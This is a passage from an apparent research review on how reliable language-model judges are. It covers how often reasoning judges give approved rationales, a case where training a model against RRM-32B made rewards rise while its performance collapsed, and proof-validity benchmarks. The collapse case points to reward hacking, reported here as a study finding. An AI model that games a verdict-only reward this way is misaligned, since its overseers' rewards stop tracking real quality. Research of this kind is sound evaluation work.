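Reasoning improved the rationales of three of the four judges but barely changed how often any of them chose the right answer. If the judges had found more of the decisive flaws and acted on them, accuracy should have risen too, unless they were already choosing correctly in those cases for other reasons. Reasoning made DeepSeek's rationales worse, both on this test set and on the other two.

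Training a judge to reason doesn't ensure good reasons if the reward depends only on the verdict. RRM-32B, a judge built to reason before deciding, was right on 74.7% of the HelpSteer3 pairs, but 59.0% of those verdicts had a rejected rationale. Qwen3-14B was right on 74.1%, and 40.0% of those verdicts had a rejected rationale. When Lai and colleagues used the two judges to train the same model, its performance kept improving with Qwen3-14B but collapsed with RRM-32B, even though the rewards rose in both cases. Across judges, the share of verdicts that were right and had an approved rationale had correlations of 0.92 to 0.96 with the later performance of the trained models, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy alone. Lai and colleagues tested only a few judges, several of them versions of the same models, so these correlations are rough.

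The finding by Feuer and colleagues that reasoning made overall verdicts easier to predict from criterion scores is closer to evidence about weighting.

Proofs are a harder test because a judge has to locate the error. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell valid proofs from invalid ones and explain what is wrong. Grading the explanations as well as the verdicts lowered the models' average success on invalid proofs by 12.3 percentage points, so some correct rejections were based on wrong or incomplete reasons. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, succeeded on only 55.8% of invalid proofs under the stricter grading. The open model gpt-oss-120b succeeded on more than 95% of valid proofs but only 32.0% of invalid ones. Lai and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b to approve rationales during R-Align's training, although comparing a rationale with a written reference is easier than finding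 the error in a proof.
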